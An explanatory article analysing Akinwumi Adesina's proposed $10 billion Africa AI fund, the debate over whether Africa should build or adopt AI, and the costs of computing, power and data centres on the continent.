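# Akinwumi Adesina's proposal for a $10 billion Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund

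## The speech and the proposal

The Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund is a proposed $10 billion investment fund for artificial intelligence (AI) in Africa. Akinwumi Adesina, a Nigerian economist who led the African Development Bank from 2015 to 2025, suggested it in a speech in Abuja, Nigeria's capital, in November 2026. He wants the fund to anchor a wider effort to mobilise $50 billion over ten years for African science, technology and industry. As of early December 2026, nobody has set up the fund, and no government, bank or company appears to have promised it money.

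An investment fund pools money from several investors, and a manager invests it under rules they have agreed. An anchor is the first money committed to the fund. If a fund needs $500 million to open and a government commits $100 million before anyone else, a pension fund that arrives later can see that somebody has already examined the manager and the terms. It also runs less risk of joining a fund that never reaches a workable size. Development financiers use the term "mobilising money" for bringing in other investors' money in this way, as distinct from spending their own.

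A development bank is a government-owned bank that lends and invests for economic development. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, and it makes up much of the cost of any large AI project.

### The Abuja speech

Adesina gave the keynote at the second Leadership Conference of the Oxford Global Think Tank. The organisers had announced it for 3 November under the theme "Leadership for a Prosperous Future", according to Ulebor (2026), in *Adesina, Sanusi, Otti to lead African prosperity talks*. The first conference, in 2025, was about Nigeria, and its theme was "Better Leadership for a Better Nigeria", according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Osinbajo, Sanusi, Saraki to debate ways out of Nigeria's leadership failure*. The second covered the whole continent. allAfrica's *African Leaders Converge On Abuja for Leadership Talks* (2026)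 lists an AI report, an "AI Virtual Centre" and an exhibition among the planned attractions, so a large AI proposal suited the programme.

Arunma Oteh, a former treasurer of the World Bank, founded the think tank. She also headed Nigeria's Securities and Exchange Commission from 2010 to 2015, according to the World Economic Forum's *Arunma Oteh*. That probably explains why one press report of the speech credits the commission's director-general with convening the conference. The previews mention the current director-general, Emomotimi Agama, only as an expected guest. In a speech published by the Abia State Government, Governor Alex Otti thanked Oteh for convening the first conference.

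Odoh (2026) gives the fuller of the two published accounts in *Former AfDB President Adesina Proposes $10bn To Fund Africa's AI Technology*, which the Nigerian newspaper Leadership put online early on 4 November. Odoh quotes Adesina describing a $10 billion fund "serving as the anchor for a much larger ambition", which is to mobilise $50 billion in ten years for the continent's "scientific, technological and industrial transformation". Odoh adds that Adesina warned of dependence on other countries if Africa fails to invest in technology and innovation. allAfrica (2026) and Babatunde (2026), in *Adesina*, reported similar appeals he had made in October.

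Two days later, the website iAfrica published a shorter article, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026). Whitehead also describes the fund as anchoring "a wider $50 billion". The full headline includes the phrase "AI race", which does not appear in the sentence that Odoh quotes.

The two accounts give the same sums but slightly different names for the fund. Odoh calls it the "African AI frontier Technology Fund" and Whitehead the "Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund". Odoh quotes Adesina as saying "I proposed", which could mean that he was recalling an earlier occasion. It could as easily be a reporter's slip for "I propose", and both headlines present the idea as new. No transcript of the keynote seems to be public, and Adesina may well have said more than the press reported, so the list below covers only what is missing from his reported words.

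### What a fund has to specify

Adesina's quoted sentence gives an amount and a broad purpose for the fund. An investor would also want to know who else is putting money in, what legal form the fund takes, who manages it, what it may buy, what it should earn and when it opens. The sentence does not cover most of these details.

Adesina gave a figure for the fund but named no one to supply the money. The omission matters because investors want different things. A government may accept a low return if the project serves a national aim, while a pension fund owes its members a competitive one. A technology company may care less about the return than about finding customers for its chips or cloud services. An earlier plan, the $60 billion Africa AI Fund declared at a summit in Kigali in April 2025, was a little more specific. It was to draw on public, private and philanthropic capital (Khoza,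 2025, *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*).

Adesina's reported words also leave the fund's legal form open. The fund could be a partnership with a fixed life, after which the manager sells everything and returns the proceeds, or a company that keeps its capital indefinitely. It could also be an account inside a development bank, which relies on the bank's staff and rules, or a new international body that governments have to create by treaty. The choice determines how long the fund takes to set up, how investors can get their money out, and what happens when a contributing government wants a say in where the money goes.

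In the quotation, Adesina does not say who would manage the fund. Choosing investments for $10 billion would require a sizeable professional staff with experience of both AI infrastructure and African markets. He could have had in mind a development bank, a private firm, a new institution or himself, but nothing in the quotation ties the fund to any of these, or to the investment platform that he now chairs.

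Adesina said more about how the money would be used, but not about the $10 billion specifically. The phrase about scientific, technological and industrial transformation describes the purpose of the wider $50 billion effort. The only indication of what the $10 billion would pay for is the fund's name, which could cover a data centre, a power plant to run it, a scholarship programme or a stake in a start-up that sells crop forecasts to farmers. These cost very different amounts and need different kinds of funding, since a data centre can charge rent while a scholarship earns nothing.

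Adesina set no target for the fund's returns, which would depend on how its money was used. He did not say whether it would make grants, lend below market rates or buy shares in the hope of profit. In February 2026 he had promoted African state assets such as ports, mines and energy infrastructure to investors, assuring them that "These are not frontier bets" and that the assets already produced cash (Adesina, 2026, *Text of the Speech Delivered by Dr. Akinwumi A. Adesina*). Investors persuaded by those visible revenues would need a different argument for a frontier technology fund.

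Adesina's ten-year timetable applies to the $50 billion. He set no date for the fund to open or to reach its first close, the point at which enough investors have signed for the manager to begin investing. The order of events matters more here than in most funds, because an anchor has to be in place before the money it is meant to attract. If the $50 billion includes the fund's $10 billion, and raising that took five years, the remaining $40 billion would have to arrive at $8 billion a year over the five years left.

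The word "anchor" is also awkward, because it normally refers to money that an investor has already committed, whereas this fund does not exist and has no known backers. It would need a government or bank willing to put down the first one or two billion dollars, and that backer would probably decide most of the questions above.

So far, the $10 billion fund is only a proposal with a name, a purpose and an amount, though readers who see the figure in a headline could easily think the fund is already raising money. Keynote speakers commonly propose ideas before producing the documents.

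### Is the $10 billion part of the $50 billion?

The reported wording can be read in two ways. The $50 billion may include the fund's $10 billion, with $40 billion coming from others, or it may all be outside money, which would bring the total with the fund to $60 billion.

The difference shows up in the mobilisation ratio, the number of dollars of outside money that each dollar of the anchor brings in:

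- If the fund is part of the total, the ratio is 40 ÷ 10, or 4 to 1.
- If the fund comes on top, it is 50 ÷ 10, or 5 to 1.

The first reading, in which the $50 billion includes the fund's own money, seems likelier. People who speak of raising $50 billion usually mean the whole sum, and Whitehead's phrase about a "wider" $50 billion also suggests a larger amount that includes the fund. The strict meaning of "mobilise" favours the second reading, since a fund does not mobilise its own money. The first reading requires less outside money, but each dollar in the fund would still have to bring in four more.

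Both ratios are valid only if the fund brings in all the outside money. Adesina may have meant instead that the fund starts the campaign, and governments, companies and universities then spend on technology for their own reasons. In that case, the $50 billion would be a target for the continent's total new spending, and no ratio would follow from it.

### What "frontier" means

The second ambiguity, in the fund's name, matters more for what the money would buy. The United Nations uses "frontier technologies" for a broad group of new technologies that includes AI. The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Growth through innovation* (2025), an issues paper for a meeting of African finance and planning ministers in April 2026, also lists automation, blockchain, the internet of things (networks of connected sensors and devices), biotechnology, nanotechnology, green industrial technologies and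 digital payments. Under this usage, the fund could pay for gene-sequencing laboratories or irrigation sensors.

AI developers use "frontier" more narrowly. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models, and training one takes enormous compute. Few people recommend that African governments try to train one. Wheeler Blog's *AI for Africa* summarises a London Business School panel that pointed to the soaring cost of training such models and agreed that the continent's governments and businesses should prioritise adapting and applying AI.

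Adesina most likely meant frontier technologies in general, with AI at the head of the list. The stated purpose of the wider effort covers science and industry as well as technology, which seems too broad for a plan to train a chatbot. He also spent a decade at a development bank, where the United Nations vocabulary is common. Odoh's version of the name, with a small "f" in "frontier", can just about be read as technology at the AI frontier, which would suggest advanced models, while Whitehead's capitals suggest AI together with other frontier technologies. Capital letters in a newspaper are poor evidence either way. A fund for frontier technologies could still pay for compute, since running and adapting existing models takes chips too, but it would be free to spend most of its money elsewhere.

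### Adesina's position

Adesina was Nigeria's agriculture minister before he moved to the African Development Bank, where he served two five-year terms, the most the bank allows. Logistafrica's *African leaders urge United States (U.S.) to embrace investment-driven partnerships* gives 31 August as the end date of his second term, which finished in 2025. The bank is based in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, and is owned by African states and a number of countries outside the continent.

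The president is the bank's chief executive and also chairs its board of directors, and *Keynote Speech by Dr. Akinwumi A. Adesina* (Adesina, 2024) lists both titles at the top. The office is influential because of how a development bank raises money. Member governments pay in part of its capital and promise more if it ever runs short. That promise lets the bank borrow cheaply from bond investors and lend to governments and companies that would pay far more to borrow on their own. The president cannot commit this money alone, because the board approves the lending, but he can propose a programme that the bank has the staff to design and the capital and borrowing power to fund.

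The bank's Feed Africa programme is a useful comparison. Quick News Africa's *AfDB unveils 10-year plan to invest $24bn in African agriculture* reports that the bank committed to invest $24 billion over ten years under the programme. Large ten-year pledges are common in development finance and do not always turn into spending, but in this case the bank had the means to lend the money itself.

Adesina no longer leads the African Development Bank or controls any public institution's money. The bank has its own AI programme with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which UNDP (2026) described in October as moving from launch to delivery. Adesina's proposed fund and the initiative are easy to confuse because their figures are similar, but nothing on record connects them.

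Adesina is now executive chairman of the Global Africa Investment Summit, which he founded with Margery Kraus of the advisory firm APCO. The organization introduces investors to African state assets. Its brochure, *Mobilizing Global Capital for Africa's Next Growth Chapter*, describes annual fees for governments and companies but no investment fund of its own. The brochure also calls Adesina "President Emeritus" of the African Development Bank, an honorary title.

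Adesina has access to heads of state. The presidents of Angola, Tanzania and Ghana came to the summit's launch in Dubai in February 2026, and few people without an office could have assembled them. The fund has no backers, and its first task is to persuade a government or a large institution to commit first. Adesina's access is very useful for that, but it does not let him make the first commitment himself.

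### Responses

By early December 2026, there was no sign in the news that anyone had pledged money to the fund, endorsed it or criticised it. Only Leadership and iAfrica seem to have reported the proposal. The organisers had expected several people in Abuja whose interest would have mattered, including Nigeria's digital economy minister, Bosun Tijani, and Kanayo Awani, an executive vice president of the African Export-Import Bank. Neither appears to have commented publicly on the proposal.

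A month without a response is weak evidence of the idea's merits. Governments and banks rarely respond to a sentence in a speech, and Adesina does not seem to have published a document that they could accept or reject. Still, no potential funder has tested the proposal in public, and no critic has yet made Adesina defend the figures.

Business Wire's *Global Africa Investment Summit Launched in Dubai to Transform Africa's Investment Landscape* quotes the presidents of Kenya and Ghana, Italy's prime minister Giorgia Meloni and the industrialist Aliko Dangote endorsing Adesina's investment summit. They spoke nine months before the Abuja speech and did not mention an AI fund, so their endorsement of the summit is not evidence of support for the fund.

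## The argument that Africa should build AI and not only use it

Adesina gave his reasons for investing in African AI in two speeches in October 2026, about three weeks before he proposed the fund. He gave the first at an awards ceremony in Johannesburg on the weekend of 10 October, and the second the following Monday at a colloquium in Lagos, where he spoke about Africa's young population.

### The speeches in Johannesburg and Lagos

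Adesina assumes that AI will change Africa whether or not Africans have a hand in it. The open question, in the words allAfrica reported from Lagos, is "whether Africa will shape that change". A continent that only buys AI lets the sellers decide how the technology changes it and ends up depending on them. To avoid that, Africa needs people who can make the technology. "We must prepare people to build it", he told the Johannesburg audience, according to Babatunde. Because these people need somewhere to work, he called for stronger universities and research laboratories, more computing infrastructure, and industries in which scientists and entrepreneurs could develop technology that Africans own.

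In Lagos, Adesina added a demographic argument. Forecasters expect about one person in four to be African by 2050, but he said that "numbers alone do not create prosperity", according to allAfrica's other report of the speech. He wanted governments to take education as seriously as roads and electricity.

The two speeches differ on what Africans should build. In Johannesburg, Adesina listed AI, semiconductors, robotics, data science and cybersecurity, and he wanted African technology that could compete globally. In Lagos, he asked for AI suited to local languages, businesses, farms and schools. A small team can build a Hausa-language adviser for farmers on a model someone else trained, but building a competitive chip industry takes decades and far more money. A finance minister could therefore accept the Lagos version and reject the Johannesburg one.

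In Lagos, Adesina also named four causes of youth unemployment: poor-quality education, scarce finance, unreliable electricity and weak institutions. The same problems would hold back an AI laboratory. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, gives a similar list for sub-Saharan Africa: electricity, digital networks, technical skills, and regulators and institutions. These problems hold back people who use AI as much as people who build it. A government could fix them, and so help both groups, before deciding which group mattered more.

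The argument combines three claims: that depending on foreign AI is risky, that producing AI brings more growth than using it, and that public money is needed because private investors will not pay. Each could be true without the others. For example, a government might fear dependence but still consider producing AI a poor investment. Adesina did not defend the claim about public money in his reported October remarks, but if private investors would pay anyway, there would be little reason for public money to anchor the fund.

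### The $1 trillion estimate

The African Development Bank's *Africa’s AI Productivity Gain* (2025) projects that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's annual output by 2035, a figure that comes up repeatedly in this debate. The consulting firm Bazara Tech conducted the study, which dates from June 2025, when Adesina was still the bank's president. The bank announced the results in December 2025, and UNDP cites them in support of the AI 10 Billion Initiative.

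The consultants worked from the top down. They started with a forecast that AI will add $25 trillion to the world economy by 2035 and then gave Africa a share of it, according to theGBJournal's *Artificial Intelligence could generate up to US $1 trillion in additional GDP* (2025). The result depends almost entirely on the share:

- At 4%, the share the consultants chose for their main scenario, Africa gains $1 trillion.
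- At 3%, roughly Africa's present share of world output, it would gain $750 billion.
- At 1%, the share in their pessimistic scenario, it gains $250 billion.

In the main scenario, Africa therefore gains more from AI than the size of its economy would suggest. The consultants call this a fair share and say it depends on faster progress in data, computing, skills, regulation and finance. That condition is demanding, because Africa scores 32 out of 100 on their index of AI readiness, against 68 for a group of 18 G20 economies, and its lowest score is for computing.

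Without the AI gain, Africa's output would reach $4.23 trillion in 2035 at 2015 prices, according to the study, so an extra $1 trillion would raise it by 24%. Reform and investment would account for at most $750 billion of that, because Africa still gains $250 billion in the study's pessimistic scenario, in which pilot projects multiply but never grow large.

Other economists expect much less. Schindler and colleagues estimate that the gain for sub-Saharan Africa would be about 4% over a decade if electricity, internet access and digital skills improve, and could be negligible if they do not, according to Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026). If 4% held for the whole continent, it would be about $170 billion on the African Development Bank's baseline, which is less than the consultants' pessimistic scenario. In the most optimistic scenario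 in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), AI raises the potential growth of developing countries from 4.1% a year to 4.9%, which would leave their output about 8% larger after ten years than it would be at the lower rate.

These estimates cover different regions and periods, so they are not exactly comparable. Still, 24% is three to six times what economists at the other two institutions expect under good conditions, so the trillion-dollar figure makes more sense as a target than as a forecast.

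Most of the gain would also come from using AI. In *Africa's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2025), the press release announcing the study, the African Development Bank assigned 58% of the gain to five sectors: agriculture, wholesale and retail trade, manufacturing, finance and health. Agriculture accounts for $200 billion and trade for $140 billion. The bank did not name the sectors behind the remaining $420 billion. Some of that may come from companies that make AI, but much of it presumably comes from transport, government and other users.

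A better rain forecast helps a farmer harvest the same extra grain wherever developers trained the model. But the model's origin affects engineers' jobs and the licence fee, which goes abroad if the model is foreign.

The study does recommend some building: training 30,000 mid-career machine-learning engineers by 2030, setting up regional computing hubs, and creating a fund with a first close of $4 billion. The consultants expected these steps to cut the cost of training and running models by 40% in regions with computing hubs, and to raise AI use among small businesses and public services by 30 percentage points. They wanted Africans to build mainly so that more Africans could afford to use AI, which is a different reason from Adesina's.

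World Bank economists expect AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones, and they attribute about two-thirds of the gap to wider adoption there. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had taken up ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. An African government could gain a lot by widening adoption, even before anyone on the continent trained a new model.

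### What Africa gains from the investment boom

The African Development Bank's economic update of November 2026 gives Adesina better support. The bank reports that African economies have little presence in the industries driving the global AI boom and take part mainly as suppliers of low-value raw materials. *Intelligence artificielle* (Camara, 2026) quotes the bank's view that the continent is making only modest gains from the current technology cycle, and reports that it should expect little benefit in the short or medium term. *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns* (Whitehead, 2026) reports the same finding in English.

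The figures accompanying the warning are mostly general economic forecasts. *Afrique : la BAD prévoit 4,6 % de croissance en 2026* (Camara, 2026) reports that the bank expects African economies to grow by 4.6% in 2026 and 4.5% in 2027, after 4.5% in 2025. They are therefore growing steadily without much help from the boom. The bank also repeated the estimate of up to $1 trillion by 2035 if Africa deploys AI inclusively.

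The warning is about companies' spending on chips, servers and data centres, and it suggests that countries supplying those goods are gaining from the boom while Africa mostly is not. It does not settle whether an African country could become a supplier. The World Bank found that developing countries already provide about half of the world's exports of products that go into AI systems. The largest exporters among them, which sell electronics, semiconductors and data-centre equipment, are all outside Africa: China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand.

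Malaysia is probably the best precedent for what Adesina said in Johannesburg. Its companies spent decades assembling and manufacturing chips before one of them, SkyeChip, launched the country's first locally designed 7-nanometre chip in 2025. An African country that started now would face a similar wait, and the boom might end before it had anything to sell.

The claim that producing AI brings more growth than using it is not true in general, but some developing countries have earned a good deal from particular stages of production, usually after many years of experience in manufacturing. Supporters of an African AI industry would have to say which stage they have in mind and why buyers would choose an African supplier.

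### The World Bank's case for small AI

The World Bank's economists say a country can adopt AI tools that already exist, adapt them to local needs, or advance the technology by building frontier models and the infrastructure behind them. They recommend that most developing countries adopt and adapt, and leave advancing for later. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, said that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*.

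The World Bank promotes what it calls small AI. Its *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) describes this as practical, affordable AI that runs on everyday devices and solves a specific local problem. The model may be small enough to work offline on a phone, or it may be a large model in a distant data centre that people reach through a voice call or text message.

Cost is the simplest argument for this approach. The World Bank expects five American technology companies to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. At that rate, they would spend as much as Adesina's proposed fund in about five days, and as much as the wider $50 billion in less than four weeks. No African programme of this size could keep up with them in training the most capable models.

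It also doesn't have to, because much of what those companies and their rivals produce is cheap or free. Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical values that a model learned in training, so anyone can download the model, run it and modify it. These models include Llama from the United States, Qwen from China, Mistral from France and Falcon from the United Arab Emirates. For a tiny fraction of what the original cost, an African start-up can train one of these models further on local-language text and sell a product built on it.

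The World Bank can also point to results in Ghana and Kenya. Rori, an AI tutor in Ghana, teaches mathematics by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a full year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. At that price, $1 million would cover 200,000 pupils, although one programme's costs and results may not carry over to a whole school system. In a randomised trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more about health and sought care more often.

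A less encouraging result came from Kenya, where an AI assistant on WhatsApp advised small businesses on stock, customers and marketing but helped only those already doing well. The World Bank concedes that the evidence is thin in general. For example, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Small AI is cheap to try, but nobody yet knows how much of it will work across a whole country.

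The hardest objection for Adesina to answer is that the money has other uses. In 2024, 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity, and 89% of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. The African Development Bank puts the continent's total financing gap at $1.3 trillion a year, according to TechTrendsKE's *Africa Faces $1.3 Trillion Annual Financing Gap, But the Funds Exist* (2026). Electricity and literacy help nearly everyone, including the people who might later build AI. Adesina himself listed poor education and unreliable power among the obstacles, so his argument gives a government good reason to spend on education and power first.

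### Replies from those who want to build

In Adesina's defence, the World Bank does not recommend simply importing AI, which often works badly outside the countries where it was developed. One tool recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria because developers had trained it on data from high-income countries, where medical practice is different. Another, which screens for an eye complication of diabetes, rejected more than 20% of nurses' images because the lighting in their clinics did not match its training data.

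Fixing such faults requires engineering skills, local data and some access to computing. The World Bank wants developing countries to expand affordable computing infrastructure and build shared collections of local-language data, which is close to what Adesina asked for in Lagos. Both want Africans to develop tools for African languages and farms. They disagree mostly about semiconductors and globally competitive technology.

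Adapting existing models can also lead to more ambitious work. India's Sarvam AI has begun developing new models as well as modifying existing ones. Lelapa AI, an African company, trained its InkubaLM model from scratch in five African languages. InkubaLM is not a frontier model, but it shows that companies can build their own models without competing with the largest American companies.

Benedict Oramah, who led the African Export-Import Bank (Afreximbank) for two terms, goes further, arguing that Africa should build its own AI models instead of remaining a supplier of data to foreign technology companies. He made the argument in ThisDay's *Benedict Oramah* (2026), an interview from the October IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok. He thinks Nigeria could use its cheap gas to power data centres, set up technology parks and attract investors.

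Oramah's argument resembles a long-standing complaint that Africa exports raw materials cheaply and buys back finished goods. The African Development Bank's November warning gives his argument some support. His proposal for gas also answers one practical objection, since a data centre with its own gas plant would not have to rely on the national grid.

The comparison with raw materials works less well for data. Nigeria can let a foreign company train on Hausa text and still use the text itself, but it can't use a barrel of crude oil it has exported. Building data centres in Nigeria also might not produce the African models Oramah wants. Cheap gas might attract foreign companies that rent the computing power to train their own models, which would bring Nigeria rent and some jobs.

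### Dependence on foreign AI

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that depending on foreign AI carries some risk. The World Bank warns that a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, control the most advanced systems. According to allAfrica's *Africa Risks Missing AI Revolution As UN Urges Borrowing*, a report by the UN Economic Commission for Africa described the continent's shortage of data centres as an economic and a sovereignty problem. Speakers at an AI and robotics conference in November went further and warned of permanent economic dependence, according to allAfrica.

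Relying on foreign AI suppliers carries several risks. A supplier could raise its prices, change a model so that a health ministry's software stops working properly, or withdraw the service because its own government ordered it to. It might also hold sensitive data about African citizens under another country's laws. The remedies differ, since a ministry worried about prices needs a choice of suppliers, while one worried about data may need a server in its own country.

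Open-weight models remove part of the risk fairly cheaply. Once a ministry has downloaded one, the developer cannot take it back, and because the models come from several countries, no single government controls them all. Cheap access is a reason to use these models now, but a weak reason to assume that open models will always be available. The World Bank has found that the share of notable new models with open releases has fallen steadily since 2020. If that trend continues, African developers could end up with models that fall further behind each year.

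Building in Africa would not end dependence either. A data centre in Lagos or a company training a Nigerian model would still need advanced chips from abroad. But a Nigerian company that owns its chips can keep using them if relations worsen, while a foreign supplier can cancel a subscription immediately. The company would need replacements after some years, and would have to buy them from the same few countries.

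The claim that dependence is risky holds up, but it justifies less than Adesina asked for in his Johannesburg speech. A government could reduce the risk considerably by keeping copies of open-weight models, avoiding contracts that tie it to one supplier, employing people who can test and replace a system, and running its most sensitive services on computers within the country. These measures require some African AI builders, but not an African chip industry.

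### The case for public money

African AI attracts some private money, but not much. African start-ups in and around AI raised just over $500 million between 2021 and 2025, according to a 2025 study by the African Development Bank's consultants. Donald Kaberuka, Adesina's predecessor at the bank, has said that there is no global shortage of capital for deploying AI, according to UNDP's *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa*. UNDP thinks the difficulty is directing money from places with a surplus, such as the pension funds of ageing countries, to African companies.

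If Kaberuka is right, investors may be staying away because they do not know the market, in which case a respected anchor investor could help. Or they may have decided that power cuts and a shortage of customers make the returns too low. Public money could persuade them to invest anyway, but it would then be compensating for problems it might have helped fix.

Private investors will not fund some useful work because they cannot collect the benefits. A company that pays to record and transcribe thousands of hours of Yoruba speech may see competitors use the results for free, and one that trains an engineer may lose her to a foreign employer. This is a good argument for spending public money on several of the things Adesina wants, including universities and research laboratories. It is much weaker for a data centre with paying tenants, which a private investor might build.

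Oramah gives an example from oil refining. He told ThisDay that Afreximbank provided $18 billion to Aliko Dangote's businesses, most of it for Dangote's oil refinery in Nigeria. He presented the first loan to the bank's board as a matter of "continental pride and continental survival" and not of credit. He stressed that a bank can provide money but needs a credible entrepreneur to carry out the project. The refinery had Dangote and customers who already bought fuel, whereas an African AI model would have to win customers from foreign competitors, some of which offer their models for free.

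African governments also have a mixed record with this kind of spending. Their past industrial policies often failed because of weak administration and tight budgets, according to the World Bank's *Africa Economic Update April 2026* (2026). Budgets are still tight. Government revenue fell from between 23% and 30% of GDP in the 2000s to 16.2% in 2024, TechTrendsKE reported, and the African Development Bank warned in November that 22 countries are at risk of debt distress. Governments' preparation for AI is also patchy. By mid-2026, Rwanda was the only one of the world's 25 low-income countries with a published national AI strategy.

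The claim about public money therefore holds for language data, training and research, and perhaps for an anchor investment that helps cautious investors consider investing, but not for AI investment as a whole. Much of the need is also among businesses that use AI or could use it. The World Bank found that the biggest reasons businesses do not adopt AI or expand its use were a lack of information and finance. A public fund could help with both, for example by lending to a Kenyan wholesaler that wants to buy software, whether or not the software is African.

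## What $10 billion could buy in computing, power and people

Adesina does not appear to have published a budget for the fund, so the figures here are estimates of what $10 billion could buy at 2026 prices. In *Financing Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, Hung, Adan and colleagues (2026) counted 46 publicly announced AI infrastructure projects in Africa between 2019 and 2025, worth a combined $12.7 billion. The fund would equal nearly four-fifths of that total.

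### Africa's computing and electricity in 2026

Engineers measure a data centre's capacity by the electrical power its computers can draw, in megawatts (MW). Africa has 360 MW of capacity in operation, 238 MW under construction and 656 MW planned, according to Africa Data Centres Association figures published by ITWeb, a South African technology news site. The association puts the continent's share of world capacity at 0.6%, although nearly a fifth of the world's people live there.

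Other estimates differ slightly. An official of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, put Africa's capacity at about 500 MW, or 1% of the world total, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa's digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power*. The newspaper's own world figure of 122 GW would make Africa's share 0.4%.

The association expects Africa to have about 1.2 GW of data centre capacity by 2030, as Aimuengheuwa (2026) reports in *Africa Holds Just 0.6% Global Data Centre Capacity*. That is roughly what the continent would have if builders finished everything now planned, so the forecast leaves almost no room for cancellations. Outside South Africa, customers fully use only about a third of the capacity companies have built, and a new data centre can take up to eight years to reach 85% occupancy.

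Few of these buildings contain many AI chips. Most developers train and run models on graphics processing units (GPUs), a market Nvidia dominates. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of Africa's GPUs. Strive Masiyiwa, the Zimbabwean founder of the technology group Cassava Technologies, said in November 2025 that Nvidia had told him only 80 of its GPUs were available on the continent (Mzekandaba, 2025). That figure seems too low for a full count and may have covered only chips that customers could rent. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) puts Africa's whole stock below the number planned for one campus in the United Arab Emirates. The MIT Kuo Sharper Center described 2,000 publicly controlled GPUs for Africa as a symbolic step and noted that India's national AI programme has 38,000.

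Only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need, according to UNDP's *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, which draws on members of Zindi, an online community for data scientists. The other 95% use ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service that limits each person's use. Most of those who rent computing power can afford only about $1,000 a month.

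Africa therefore has both empty data centres and researchers who cannot get computing time. This is probably because most of the empty space has no GPUs, and few researchers could pay full price if it did. A fund could put chips into existing buildings and let universities use them cheaply.

Electricity is harder to arrange. Almost 600 million Africans have none, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026). Ethiopia's power stations can generate about 9,500 MW, less than the 10,000 MW that OpenAI has committed to its Stargate data centres. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) considers electricity the main constraint on new data centres in Africa, particularly in South Africa.

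Electricity prices vary widely between countries. Businesses in Kenya paid 18 US cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2025, according to GlobalPetrolPrices' *Kenya electricity prices*. The company's *South Africa electricity prices* gives 14.3 cents, *Nigeria electricity prices* 4.9 cents and *Egypt electricity prices* 4.1 cents. Nairametrics (2026) found that Ethiopian businesses paid 1.9 cents at the end of 2025, thanks to large hydroelectric dams.

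These are averages, and other sources give different figures. Nigeria's electricity regulator put average 2025 tariffs at 8 cents in Nigeria, 22 in Kenya and 27 in South Africa, according to APGC's *Nigeria Recorded Africa's Lowest Power Tariff in 2025*. A very large customer might negotiate a lower price. A low tariff also saves less where the grid often fails, because the data centre then has to run its own generators.

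### The cost of a 100 MW data centre

A 100 MW data centre would be large for Africa, where it would add more than a quarter to the capacity in operation. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, in which a research group explains how it estimates the cost of AI data centres, uses a price of $38 million per megawatt. Chips, servers and networking account for $26 million of that, and land, buildings and electrical works for the other $12 million. The capital cost is then:

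100 MW × $38 million = $3.8 billion

These are largely American prices, but the Africa Data Centres Association's figures give a similar result. The association puts a standard building at about $11.3 million per megawatt worldwide and fitting it out for AI at another $15 million to $25 million per megawatt, which comes to $2.6 billion to $3.6 billion for 100 MW. African builders pay extra for backup power and imported equipment.

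The newest chips cost more. Young Liu, chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn, estimates that 1 GW of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems would cost up to $47 billion, as Mujtaba reports in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At that price, 100 MW of these systems, or about 25,600 GPUs, would cost $4.7 billion.

Electricity use depends on how busy the computers are and how much power goes on cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI assumes that an American AI data centre runs at 71% of its capacity on average and uses 1.14 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the data centre would use:

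100 MW × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × 0.71 = about 709,000 megawatt-hours

That is less than 0.1% of the 1,028 million megawatt-hours Africa needed in 2025, according to the estimate in bne IntelliNews' *Africa's data centre boom triggers shift in power investment priorities*. Multiplying the smaller amount by the price per megawatt-hour gives the yearly bill.

The computers also wear out or fall behind newer ones. If the owner replaces the chips and networking once, after five years, at the original price of $2.6 billion, the equipment and building will cost $6.4 billion over ten years. The table adds the cost of ten years of electricity at the business prices given above.

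| Country | Price per megawatt-hour | Electricity per year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | $19 | $13 million | $6.5 billion |
| Egypt | $41 | $29 million | $6.7 billion |
| Nigeria | $49 | $35 million | $6.7 billion |
| South Africa | $143 | $101 million | $7.4 billion |
| Kenya | $180 | $128 million | $7.7 billion |

The Kenyan electricity bill is more than nine times the Ethiopian one, but the total cost is only about 18% higher. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* treats electricity costs in China and America as "essentially rounding errors" beside hardware and construction. They would matter more in Kenya, where they would equal about a quarter of what the owner would need to set aside each year for new chips. In any country, the electricity bill would rise by 26% if the building were less efficient and used 1.44 units of electricity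 for each unit that reached the computers, an average Epoch AI cites for larger data centres.

How long the computers last affects the cost of a data centre much more than the price of power does. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs about $8.5 million per megawatt each year, including staff, maintenance, taxes and the cost of capital, which are not in the table. The figure rises to about $13 million if the computers last three years and falls to $7 million if they last seven. Over ten years, the 100 MW data centre would cost between $7 billion and $13 billion, the upper end of which is more than the whole fund.

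Customers would pay some of this back, but they might arrive too late. If a data centre takes eight years to fill and its chips last five, the owner has to replace the first chips before the centre is full. It would be safer to install chips as customers sign contracts, even if that meant losing some bulk discounts.

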